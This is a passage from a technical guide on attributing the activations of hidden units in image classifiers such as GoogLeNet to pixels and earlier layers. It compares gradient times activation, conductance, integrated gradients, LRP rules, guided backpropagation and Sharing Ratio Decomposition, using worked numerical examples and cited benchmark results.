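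Olah and colleagues replace this rule during the backward pass with one that shares the gradient in proportion to the activations. The four gradients become 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and the attributions become 2.5, 1.6, 0 and 0.1. A small change in one activation now causes only a small change in the attributions. However, the attributions add up to 4.2 instead of 5, the value they should explain. This relaxed gradient describes a smoother network than the one that classified the photograph. It is reasonable for finding stable patterns but not for predicting the exact effect of a small change.

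A programmer's question on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes code for such a relaxation. For the backward pass, it replaces the maximum with

$$
\frac{\mathrm{avg}(x^2)}{0.01 + \mathrm{avg}(|x|)}
$$

where avg is the average over the pooling window. For the example window, this is also about 4.2. A comment in the code describes the gradients as proportional to the activations, but this is only roughly true if the whole expression is differentiated. The gradients are then about 0.58, 0.38, −0.42 and −0.22, so the weakest activations get negative gradients that the proportional rule would never give them. Anyone who uses the formula should check which version their code computes, because a negative class attribution might come from the correction. The programmer also reports that the code is slow and can run out of memory.

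Pooling also leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. GoogLeNet's pooling windows are 3 positions wide and move 2 positions at a time, so positions along each axis alternate between lying in one window and lying in two. On the two-dimensional grid, a unit lies in one, two or four windows and receives gradient from each. Two units with equal activations can get quite different attributions just because of where they fall in the pooling grid.

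Olah and colleagues also cancel this pattern when they compute spatial attributions. One way is to average the attributions over every 2 × 2 block of neighbouring positions. Each block includes one position covered by four windows, two covered by two windows and one covered by a single window, so the differences in coverage even out. Averaging makes the map coarser, and the blocks may need to be larger if the signal passes through several pooling layers. It is best to keep the uncorrected values in the record and smooth only the map.

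Another approach is to take the gradients from a different network. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) computes maps from a surrogate model whose accuracy and predictions closely match those of the original. The maps have less noise as measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, because blurring any map would also lower its total variation. Using a surrogate is also risky for work on hidden units, because two networks can make the same predictions while using a particular channel differently.

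### Matching the two halves of a record

An activation and a gradient can each be correct and still give a meaningless product. The two must agree on five things.

| What must match | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| Image and crop | The activation and the gradient describe different pixels. Even a small shift of the crop can move an ear to a neighbouring position. |
| Forward pass | Random training steps, such as dropout, switch off different units on each pass, so the gradient belongs to a different state of the network. |
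| Layer and side of the ReLU | Silent units can get large attributions although they passed nothing on. |
| Position | The product combines a unit's activation with the gradient of a neighbour, which may even have the opposite sign. |
| Logit | The number describes the effect on another class. |

It is easy to mix values from before and after the ReLU by mistake, because doing so doesn't change the attributions of active units. Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of −4, and the gradient of the logit with respect to the unit's output is 2. After the ReLU, the activation is 0, so the class attribution is 0 × 2 = 0. Before the ReLU, the value is −4 but the gradient is 0, so the attribution is again 0. Multiplying the pre-activation by the gradient from after the ReLU gives −8, which attributes a strong negative effect to a unit that had none. For a channel like 379, which is usually inactive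 and has an average pre-activation of about −200, such false values would dominate any average.

Software settings can cause this mistake. The *Neuron Attribution* page in the documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, describes attributing to either the inputs or the outputs of a layer, so the record should include which one the code used. Some networks also overwrite the pre-activation in memory when they apply the ReLU. A stored "pre-activation" that is never negative suggests this has happened. Copying the value before the ReLU runs preserves it.

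The choice of logit also needs a rule, because the labelled and predicted classes differ for a misclassified photograph, and an average that mixes the two has no clear meaning. Recording both logits avoids this problem. Label lists can also contain an extra blank entry at the start, which can cause an off-by-one error that assigns every attribution to the next class on the list.

A quick test that can catch most of these errors is to lower a unit's activation by 1 per cent, keep the rest of the layer fixed, and run the later layers again. The logit should fall by about 1 per cent of the unit's class attribution, or rise if the attribution is negative. For example, if the attribution is 3, the logit should fall by about 0.03. The test requires the ordinary gradient, since the relaxed one gives different values by design. It also needs some active units, because a silent unit would show no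 change.

### Conductance

Even a perfectly matched record relies on a gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues give three small examples of how common measures of importance can go wrong.

In one example, a unit computes $y = 2x$ from an input $x$, and the output is $\min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints "max", but the argument only works with "min".) At $x = 1$, the unit's value is 2 and the output is capped at 1. The gradient is zero, so gradient times activation assigns the unit no importance, even though setting the unit to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

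Gradient times activation can also be too large. Suppose the unit is $y = x$ and the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$. At $x = 1.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so the unit's attribution is eleven times the output. (As printed, the example places $x$ just below 1, where the gradient is actually zero. The overshoot appears just above 1.)

The last example concerns internal influence, a measure from earlier work that averages the gradient along a path of inputs but does not multiply it by the change in the unit. If $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The internal influence of $y$ is +1, which has the wrong sign.

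Conductance deals with all three, because it averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual image $x$. For a unit $y$, a pixel $i$ and the network's output $F$, the formula multiplies the unit's effect on the output by the pixel's effect on the unit:

$$
\mathrm{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha
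$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Adding these values over all pixels gives the unit's total conductance. The totals for all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, provided that no path bypasses the layer. In the example with the output stuck at 1, the gradient is 1 until $y$ reaches 1 and 0 afterwards, so the unit's conductance is 1, the full change in the output.

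Conductance is always relative to a baseline. In the earlier example of the dog on the lawn, unit $u$ has a class attribution of 3 but a total conductance of only 1, because its bias already keeps it active on a blank input. A unit in mixed5b that responds equally to a black image and to a photograph of a black cat has zero conductance for every class. This may correctly describe what changed from the baseline, but it doesn't mean that the unit contributes nothing to the logit.

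When Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off channels one at a time in the test described earlier, the fall in the logit had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and about 0.49 with internal influence. Gradient times activation scored higher than both, but that test favours it. They also removed the channels with the highest conductance, and the network's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals out of 5,484 channels. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. They give no such count for gradient times activation, so it can't be compared with conductance on this measure.

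Their other experiment tested whether a measure could find channels that are useful for a whole class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes. One set contained dog breeds, one contained types of water vessel, and two were random. Each class had about 50 images, with 30 for choosing channels and training and 20 for testing. For each measure, the researchers added up the importance of every channel over a class's training images, kept the highest-scoring channels, and trained a simple linear classifier on those alone. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20 per cent. Over the four sets, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

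| Measure used to choose channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance did best throughout, but its lead was largest at five channels and had shrunk to about 3 points over gradient times activation by 20 channels. Results for individual sets were less regular. On the water vessels, five channels chosen by gradient times activation gave 32.9 per cent, below the 37.8 per cent for plain activation, and internal influence did slightly better than conductance with 15 channels. With about 20 test images per class, a gap of one or two points on one set is a difference of one or two photographs.

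The experiment is good evidence against using raw activation to choose channels. It is weaker evidence that conductance measures importance correctly, because a channel can help a new classifier distinguish two classes even if the original network hardly uses it for that purpose.

### A cheaper way to compute it

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images because their implementation of conductance scaled poorly. It tracked the effect of every pixel on every unit along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues show that this is unnecessary for the total conductance. By the chain rule, the effects of all the pixels on a unit at one point of the path add up to the rate at which the unit itself is changing, so

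$$
\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha
\approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(j)})}{\partial y}\left(y(x^{(j)}) - y(x^{(j-1)})\right)
$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the baseline, $x^{(n)}$ is the actual image, and the points between them are evenly spaced. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, then adds up these products. Suppose a unit's activation goes from 0 to 1, 3 and 4, with gradients of 2, 2 and −1 at the three steps. Its conductance is approximately 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Gradient times activation uses only the values at the actual image and gives −1 × 4 = −4.

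One backward pass per step covers every unit in the layer, and standard software can do it. However, this shortcut gives only each unit's total conductance. Mapping how the conductance through a particular unit is distributed over the pixels still requires that unit's gradients with respect to the pixels.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested their version on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10 per cent of units that differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values together, and compared the change in the top class's score with the change that each method predicted. They subtracted the mean score over all classes from the top score. The average errors were:

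| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

DeepLIFT compares a unit's value on the image with its value on a baseline and passes the differences back through the network by fixed rules, so it doesn't need a series of steps. It had the smallest error in both layers and took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps. Shrikumar and colleagues hesitate to recommend it in every case because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are built differently.

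The plain gradient did as well as conductance here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere, because gradients fail when a unit's effect has saturated. For a large collection, it makes sense to compute gradient times activation for every record, then conductance for the units that a claim depends on. If the two have opposite signs, as in the example with 5 and −4, the unit's effect changed somewhere between the baseline and the photograph, and only switching the unit off will show what it contributes to the actual logit.

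## Tracing a unit's activation to pixels

A class attribution doesn't locate the evidence for a unit's activation in the photograph. For that we need a unit map over the pixels. Most methods that explain a class score can produce one, because only the starting point of the backward pass has to change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, write the same computation for any layer as

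$$S(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\langle p, h(x)\rangle$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's output and $p$ is a block of the same size. The angle brackets multiply the two blocks number by number and add up the products. If $p$ contains a 1 at one unit and 0 everywhere else, that unit is the target.

### Choosing the target

A channel has one activation at each position, so "what made channel 76 fire?" is ambiguous. If a claim concerns a particular activation sample, the attribution target should be the same channel at the same position. The attribution map then stays within that unit's receptive field.

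Using the channel's maximum as the target gives the map for the unit with the highest activation. This is convenient for comparing many photographs, but it ignores every other position where the channel was active. If two positions have nearly equal activations, a tiny change in the photograph can move the map from one object to another, so the record should include the position of the maximum.

The sum over all positions covers every place where the channel fired, but opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a filter with weights −1 and 1 slides along a row of pixels that get steadily brighter. Every unit fires, and each pixel between the two ends raises one unit and lowers the next by the same amount. The gradient of the sum is therefore zero except at the two end pixels. Making separate maps for a few positions avoids this cancellation.

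The target can also be the unit's value before or after the ReLU. The choice matters when the unit is silent, as $u$ was in the earlier photograph with fur, grass and no ear. The map after the ReLU was blank. With the pre-activation of −1.5 as the target, the map is 0 for ear, 0.5 for fur and −3 for grass, plus 1 from the bias, which shows that the unit is silent because of the grass.

The pre-activation is therefore a good default for a single unit, but a poor choice for a sum over positions, because the positions where the channel doesn't fire can dominate the sum. For channel 379, the curve detector with an average pre-activation of about −200, the map would mostly show why the channel didn't fire.

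### The plain gradient

In a ReLU network, the gradient is a product of the weights along the way, with the silent units removed. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, write it as a chain of matrices. If the chain starts at the pre-activation of unit $k$ in layer $L$, it is

$$g = W_1M_1\,W_2M_2\cdots W_{L-1}M_{L-1}\,w_k$$

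where $w_k$ contains the weights into the unit and $W_l$ contains the weights of layer $l$. The mask $M_l$ has a 1 for each active unit in layer $l$ and a 0 for each silent one.

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and neither uses the layers above the unit. The result measures the unit's sensitivity to each pixel, not the pixel's contribution.

Gradient maps are also noisy, with neighbouring pixels often taking very different values. The gradient for a colour photograph has three values per pixel, which a display has to reduce to one. For their segmentation experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the largest absolute value of the three. This makes a clearer picture but removes the sign, so a viewer can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation.

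### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value, as in the three-region example, adds almost no computation, but with pixels the result depends on which colour the network represents as zero.

Suppose black is 0, white is 1, and a unit detects dark lines with the weights 1, −2, 1. On the pixels 1, 0, 1, its value is 2. Gradient times input gives attributions of 1, 0 and 1, so the middle pixel gets 0 even though it is the dark line. Many networks subtract an average colour before the first layer. If that average is 0.5, the pixels become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and the attributions become 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The photograph is the same and the unit's value is still 2, but the middle pixel now has the largest attribution.

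Gradient times input therefore has an implicit baseline, the colour that the network represents as zero. A pixel of that colour always gets zero attribution, whatever its effect on the unit.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods produce much sharper pictures by changing how the backward pass goes through a ReLU. Deconvolution is Zeiler and Fergus's method, and guided backpropagation comes from Springenberg and colleagues. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give the rules side by side. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and let $R$ be the gradient that reaches its output on the backward pass. The value that continues towards the pixels is

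$$
T = \begin{cases}
R\cdot[y>0] & \text{plain gradient}\\
R\cdot[R>0] & \text{deconvolution}\\
R\cdot[y>0]\cdot[R>0] & \text{guided backpropagation}
\end{cases}
$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. For four ReLUs, the rules could give the following values:

| | ReLU A | ReLU B | ReLU C | ReLU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Incoming gradient $R$ | 2 | −4 | 5 | −2 |
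| Plain gradient | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU B is active and lowers the target, but both altered rules remove its contribution. If B detected grass and suppressed the unit, the map would omit that influence. Deconvolution also passes a signal through ReLU C, even though C was inactive and had no effect on the unit. The resulting maps are no longer gradients of anything the network computes.

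A more serious objection is that the maps depend very little on the chosen unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with a photograph of a house. They kept the masks recording which ReLUs were active and the switches recording which value each pooling window had selected. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting maps barely differed, particularly for deeper layers. The area they covered depended on the size of the receptive field and stayed much the same even with random weights.

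The masks and switches can produce a recognisable picture because they contain a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a separate network to reconstruct photographs from a layer's output together with this information. Using both the masks and the switches gave a reconstruction error 15 per cent lower than using the switches alone and 46 per cent lower than using the masks alone. Every unit shares the same masks and switches in the layers below it, so the pictures for different units can easily be similar.

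Nie and colleagues measured how much the maps depend on the target, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the VGG-16 classifier. For each photograph, they chose two class logits at random, computed a map for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the other two barely changed.

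They also prove that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the photograph in a simple network with random weights, if the network has enough filters. For example, a two-pixel patch can be drawn as an arrow, and eight filters as arrows spaced evenly around a circle. The ReLU keeps the four filters on the patch's side. Their sideways parts cancel, so their sum points in the same direction as the patch. A plain gradient gives these filters a mixture of positive and negative weights, which produces noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the sum resembles the patch whatever the target. Deconvolution does much the same once the network includes max pooling. In a trained network, patches that match no filter drop out, so the result is a partial copy of the photograph.

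The evidence is weaker for hidden units than for class logits. Nie and colleagues extend their argument to hidden units by comparing the weights into two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They found that the two histograms of weights were very similar, and inferred that the maps of any two units in the layer would be almost the same. But histograms ignore which input each weight belongs to, so two units could have identical histograms and respond to different things. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared hidden units directly, though they judged the similarity by eye.

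The two papers' findings on the plain gradient also conflict. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that its maps barely changed with the chosen unit, while Nie and colleagues found large changes between classes. The papers used different networks and targets, and they also compared maps in different ways. Two noisy maps with opposite signs are far apart numerically but can look alike when a display shows only their strength. Whichever method is used, it therefore helps to compute maps for several other active channels at the same position, because a region that is bright in all of them is not good evidence about the channel under study.

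Zheng and colleagues defend a narrower use of the altered rules, arguing that these maps represent the information in the image that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. If they are right, a guided map might help to show which parts of a photograph the network's filters preserved up to a certain layer. It would still be a poor way to distinguish one unit in that layer from another.

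### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit. Like conductance, it averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$, but here the unit itself is the output. It then multiplies each average by the change in the pixel. For a target $T$, the attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$
\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha
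$$

The attributions add up to $T(x) - T(x')$, so they are complete with respect to the change from the baseline.

Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 2)$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ in the photograph and both at 0 in the baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, the unit outputs 0 for the first half and is active for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each input. Multiplying it by the change in each input gives attributions of 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, which add up to the unit's value of 2. Gradient times input gives 3 and 1, which add up to 4, so it needs a bias term of −2 to reach the same total.

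Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Each step needs a backward pass, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. If the attributions don't add up to the change in the unit's activation, more steps should reduce the gap.

The main difficulty is the choice of baseline. For the dark-line detector on the pixels 1, 0, 1, three plain baselines give different maps:

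| Baseline | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| White (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three maps are complete because the unit's value is 0 on any uniform image. With the black baseline, all the attribution goes to the white pixels around the line, and with the white baseline, it all goes to the line itself. We can't use completeness to tell which baseline is appropriate.

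*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common baselines, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, and samples from the training set. The right choice depends on what counts as absent for the claim being made. A blurred copy keeps the broad colours and removes fine detail, so it suits a claim about edges or texture. Averaging attributions over many training photographs used as baselines reduces the dependence on any one colour but requires a separate set of steps for each photograph. The record should also include the unit's value on the baseline.

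The straight line adds another assumption. The images between a black image and a photograph are darkened versions of the photograph. The network may respond to them differently than to its training images, but their gradients still affect the average.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation from one unit

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes a quantity called relevance backwards from one layer to the next. To explain a hidden unit, we give that unit a relevance equal to its activation and every other unit in its layer a relevance of zero. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

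$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j
$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the unit map. In the lawn example, if the bias counts as an input, the rule returns the unit map of $u$ from before: 3 for ear, 0.5 for fur, −3 for grass and 1 for the bias. Because this basic rule matches gradient times input in simple ReLU networks, it has the same noise and the same hidden baseline.

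People often use the z⁺ rule, which considers only the positive contributions, to get cleaner maps. If we ignore the bias, the ear gets 3/3.5 of the relevance of 1.5, or about 1.29, the fur gets 0.5/3.5, or about 0.21, and the grass gets nothing. These attributions add up to the activation without a bias term, so the map looks complete even though it leaves out the grass. The rule guarantees this total by rescaling the positive contributions, so the total can't be used to check the map.

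The more general αβ rule weights the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. With α = 2 and β = 1, the ear gets 2.57, the fur 0.43 and the grass −1.5. The grass is visible again, but β sets the size of its value. If the grass contributed −0.1 instead of −3, it would still get the entire negative share, because it is the only negative input.

The z⁺ rule can also produce maps that barely depend on the starting unit. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the input directly below it and one third to the other input. If we start from the left unit, the relevance is split 67 to 33 per cent after one layer, 56 to 44 after two, and 51 to 49 after four. Starting from the right unit gives the same numbers in reverse, so the two maps are nearly identical after four layers.

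Zheng and colleagues summarise the general result: the z⁺ rule multiplies matrices with no negative entries, and the product approaches a matrix that can produce only one pattern. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that this convergence happens only when a method changes the backward pass, so true gradients don't have the problem. Fewer matrices separate an early-layer unit from the pixels, so its z⁺ map should retain more information about the unit.

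LRP needs only one backward pass per unit, but it requires a choice of rule for each type of layer. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) started LRP at hidden units in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents trained to play Atari games. They kept the units in the final hidden layer that accounted for 90 per cent of the relevance to the agent's output. They computed an input map for each of these units, weighted it by the unit's relevance, and averaged the results over 50 inputs. Each separate map explains one unit, but the weighted total also depends on the agent's output because the weights do. They repeated their main results with gradient-based and perturbation methods, which is sensible because the correct map is unknown.

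### When inputs interact

The result of integrated gradients also depends on the path from the baseline to the photograph. Suppose a photograph shows both an ear and an eye, and a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if an ear is present and 0 if not, and $b$ is 1 if an eye is present and 0 if not. The unit's value is 1 for this photograph, and it would be 0 if either the ear or the eye were missing.

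| Path | Ear | Eye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both together, in a straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add the ear, then the eye | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the eye, then the ear | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start from a baseline that already has the ear | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the ear first does nothing, because the eye is still missing. Adding the eye then raises the unit from 0 to 1, so the eye gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the ear. Each row is complete, and nothing about the unit favours one row over the other. The straight line treats the two inputs equally, which is a reasonable convention, but it hides that the unit needs both.

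*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every method of this kind relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report them. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods therefore disagree outside invented examples too, though the comparison covered predictions rather than hidden units.

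*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges the objection and suggests that interfaces could display how much an attribution depends on the path. Olah and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't arise between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they say attributions between high-level features and the output have been much more consistent than attributions to the input. They base this second claim on their experience with the method, not on a published measurement.

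The first part is right if the target is the pre-activation. For the ear-and-eye unit, the pre-activation is $a + b - 1$, so each input contributes 1 on every path from a baseline of zeros. The attributions depend on the path only after the ReLU. The baseline matters even before the ReLU, since the ear gets an attribution of zero if the baseline already contains it.

Neither part helps much with pixels, since many ReLUs and pooling steps separate them from a deep unit. Olah and colleagues also doubt that pixels are a good choice for attribution, because a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and changes with brightness and contrast. Pixel attributions also fail measured tests of additivity, as the next section describes. It is therefore sensible to base a claim about pixels on integrated gradients computed with at least two baselines, and to name only the regions that stand out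 with every baseline.

### Attributing to the whole vector

A different approach is to explain all the channels at a position together. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, pair the activation vector at one position with a map of the pixels that produced it. They call the map an instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF, because it narrows the receptive field to the evidence in one image. They prefer vectors because single channels are often polysemantic, and a combination of channels may represent a concept more cleanly.

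For convolutional networks, they compute the map with a method called Sharing Ratio Decomposition. The vector $v_j$ at position $j$ is a sum of contributions $\hat v_{i\to j}$ from the positions $i$ in the layer below. Each position's share is

$$
\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i\to j},\, v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}
$$

A contribution that points in the same direction as the final vector gets a large share, and the shares add up to 1. The map for position $j$ is the sum of the maps from the layer below, each multiplied by its share. The process starts at the pixels, where each pixel's map is the pixel itself.

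This explains the vector as a whole, and can be wrong for a single channel. Suppose the vector is (4, 2), with (4, 0) contributed by position A and (0, 2) by position B. A's share is 16/20, or 80 per cent, and B's is 4/20. But the second channel's value of 2 came entirely from B, so the vector's map would direct someone studying that channel mainly to the wrong position.

Channels that the ReLU sets to zero can distort the shares further, because Kim and colleagues use the vector from before the ReLU. Suppose that vector is (1, −10), with A contributing (1, 0) and B contributing (0, −10). B then gets 99 per cent of the share, even though only the first channel is active after the ReLU and its value comes entirely from A.

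Kim and colleagues describe the mismatch from the other direction. Scoring the whole vector from separate channel attributions requires combining them, and the result depends on how they are combined. In their example, one source has attributions of 1 and −1 to two channels, and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the values gives 0 and 0.8, so the second source ranks higher. Adding absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. They state that this is not a flaw in channel-level attribution when the question concerns a single channel. A study of one hidden unit should therefore keep the unit as its target and use the vector's map only for claims about everything the layer detected at that position.

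In another experiment in the paper, Kim and colleagues studied single features, which they took from a vision transformer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active features. For each feature, they added image patches to a blank canvas in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Ordering the patches by attribution generally worked better than ordering them by the feature's own activation at each patch. A version of LRP adapted to transformers did best, followed closely by integrated gradients. For a feature they labelled "despair", the highest activation was on an irrelevant patch of background, while attribution highlighted spilled pills. Transformers mix information from distant patches much earlier than convolutional networks do, so attribution's advantage may be smaller in a convolutional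 network.

### Choosing a method

Kim and colleagues also compare the methods on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The pointing score is the fraction of maps whose highest value falls on the object. For the fidelity score, they set 200 random pixels to zero and correlate the drop in the class logit with the total attribution of those pixels.

| Method | Pointing, VGG-16 | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 |
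|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.793 | 0.093 | 0.654 | 0.063 |
| Gradient times input | 0.781 | −0.013 | 0.639 | −0.018 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.022 | 0.871 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.869 | −0.017 | 0.759 | −0.016 |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | 0.855 | 0.098 | 0.543 | 0.012 |
| Sharing Ratio Decomposition, pixel scale | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.953 | 0.082 |

Guided backpropagation finds the object more often than the plain gradient but predicts changes in the logit less well. We would expect this if it mostly reproduces the prominent parts of the photograph. Sharing Ratio Decomposition has the best pointing scores in the table, but its fidelity on VGG-16 is lower than the plain gradient's.

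These were class maps, so the ranking may differ for hidden units. All the fidelity scores are close to zero. Changing 200 scattered pixels out of about 50,000 is a small and unnatural intervention, and its effect may be a poor guide to the effect of removing an ear. The scores are therefore a weak basis for choosing between gradient times input and integrated gradients, but they show that a map can highlight the right object without predicting how its pixels affect the network's output.

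For most claims about one unit, a reasonable first step is to attribute its pre-activation at one position to the input pixels, using gradient times input for every sample and integrated gradients for the samples that matter most.

| Method | What it estimates for a unit | Cost per unit | Main weakness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The effect of a small change in each pixel | One backward pass | Noisy, and doesn't measure contribution | To study sensitivity |
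| Gradient times input | Each pixel's contribution relative to zero | One backward pass | Gives nothing to pixels represented as zero | As a first map for many samples |
| Deconvolution | The image structure recovered by an altered backward pass | One backward pass | Depends little on the chosen unit | Only to reproduce older work |
| Guided backpropagation | The image structure that passed through active ReLUs | One backward pass | Depends little on the chosen unit and drops inhibition | To illustrate visible structure, not to compare units |
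| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's share of the change from a baseline | One backward pass per step | Depends on the baseline and the path | For important samples, with at least two baselines |
| LRP, basic rule | Much the same as gradient times input | One backward pass, with a rule for each layer type | Noisy, with a hidden baseline | If the software already supports it |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | A share of the positive evidence | One backward pass, with a rule for each layer type | Hides inhibition, and maps of different units converge | For units in early layers, alongside a signed map |
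| Sharing Ratio Decomposition | The share of the whole activation vector | A layer-by-layer pass with special code | Can point away from a single channel's evidence | For claims about all the channels at a position |

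## Tracing a unit's activation to the layer before it

An attribution for a unit can stop at an earlier hidden layer instead of going back to the pixels. The contributing parts are then detectors for edges, textures or short curves. For example, channel 379 in the mixed3b layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detects curves. The layer below, mixed3a, has 256 channels on a 28 × 28 grid. One unit of channel 379 takes input from a 5 × 5 block of that grid, so its activation depends on 6,400 numbers from mixed3a.

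Hidden activations have two advantages over pixels here. They are never negative after a ReLU, so a negative product of gradient and activation always means that a detector is lowering the unit's activation. An activation of zero also clearly means that the detector is inactive, whereas the colour represented by a pixel value of zero depends on the preprocessing.

### Excitation and inhibition

Multiplying each earlier activation by its gradient, as before, gives an attribution vector with one entry $a_{k,x,y}$ for each channel $k$ and position $(x,y)$ of the earlier layer. The sum of the entries estimates the target. Hamblin and colleagues keep the positive and negative entries apart, which gives an excitation total and an inhibition total:

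$$
S^+ = \sum_{k,x,y}\max(a_{k,x,y},0), \qquad
S^- = \sum_{k,x,y}\min(a_{k,x,y},0), \qquad
S = S^+ + S^-
$$

Adding over channels only, at each position, turns the same entries into two maps:

$$
M^+(x,y) = \sum_k \max(a_{k,x,y},0), \qquad
M^-(x,y) = \sum_k \min(a_{k,x,y},0)
$$

Adding contributions across channels before splitting them by sign can cancel them out. For example, if an arc channel contributes 6 and a line channel contributes −6 at one position, adding them first gives 0, the same value as a patch of blank sky. Splitting by sign first puts 6 in the positive map and −6 in the negative map.

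We display the maps by enlarging them to the size of the photograph and laying them over it in two colours. The earlier warning about enlarged heatmaps still applies, but the possible error is smaller because a unit in mixed3a depends on a patch at most 59 pixels wide, compared with 91 for channel 379, by the receptive-field formula. If that is too coarse, we can make a pixel map for each of the few mixed3a units with the largest attributions.

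### How well the sum tracks the target

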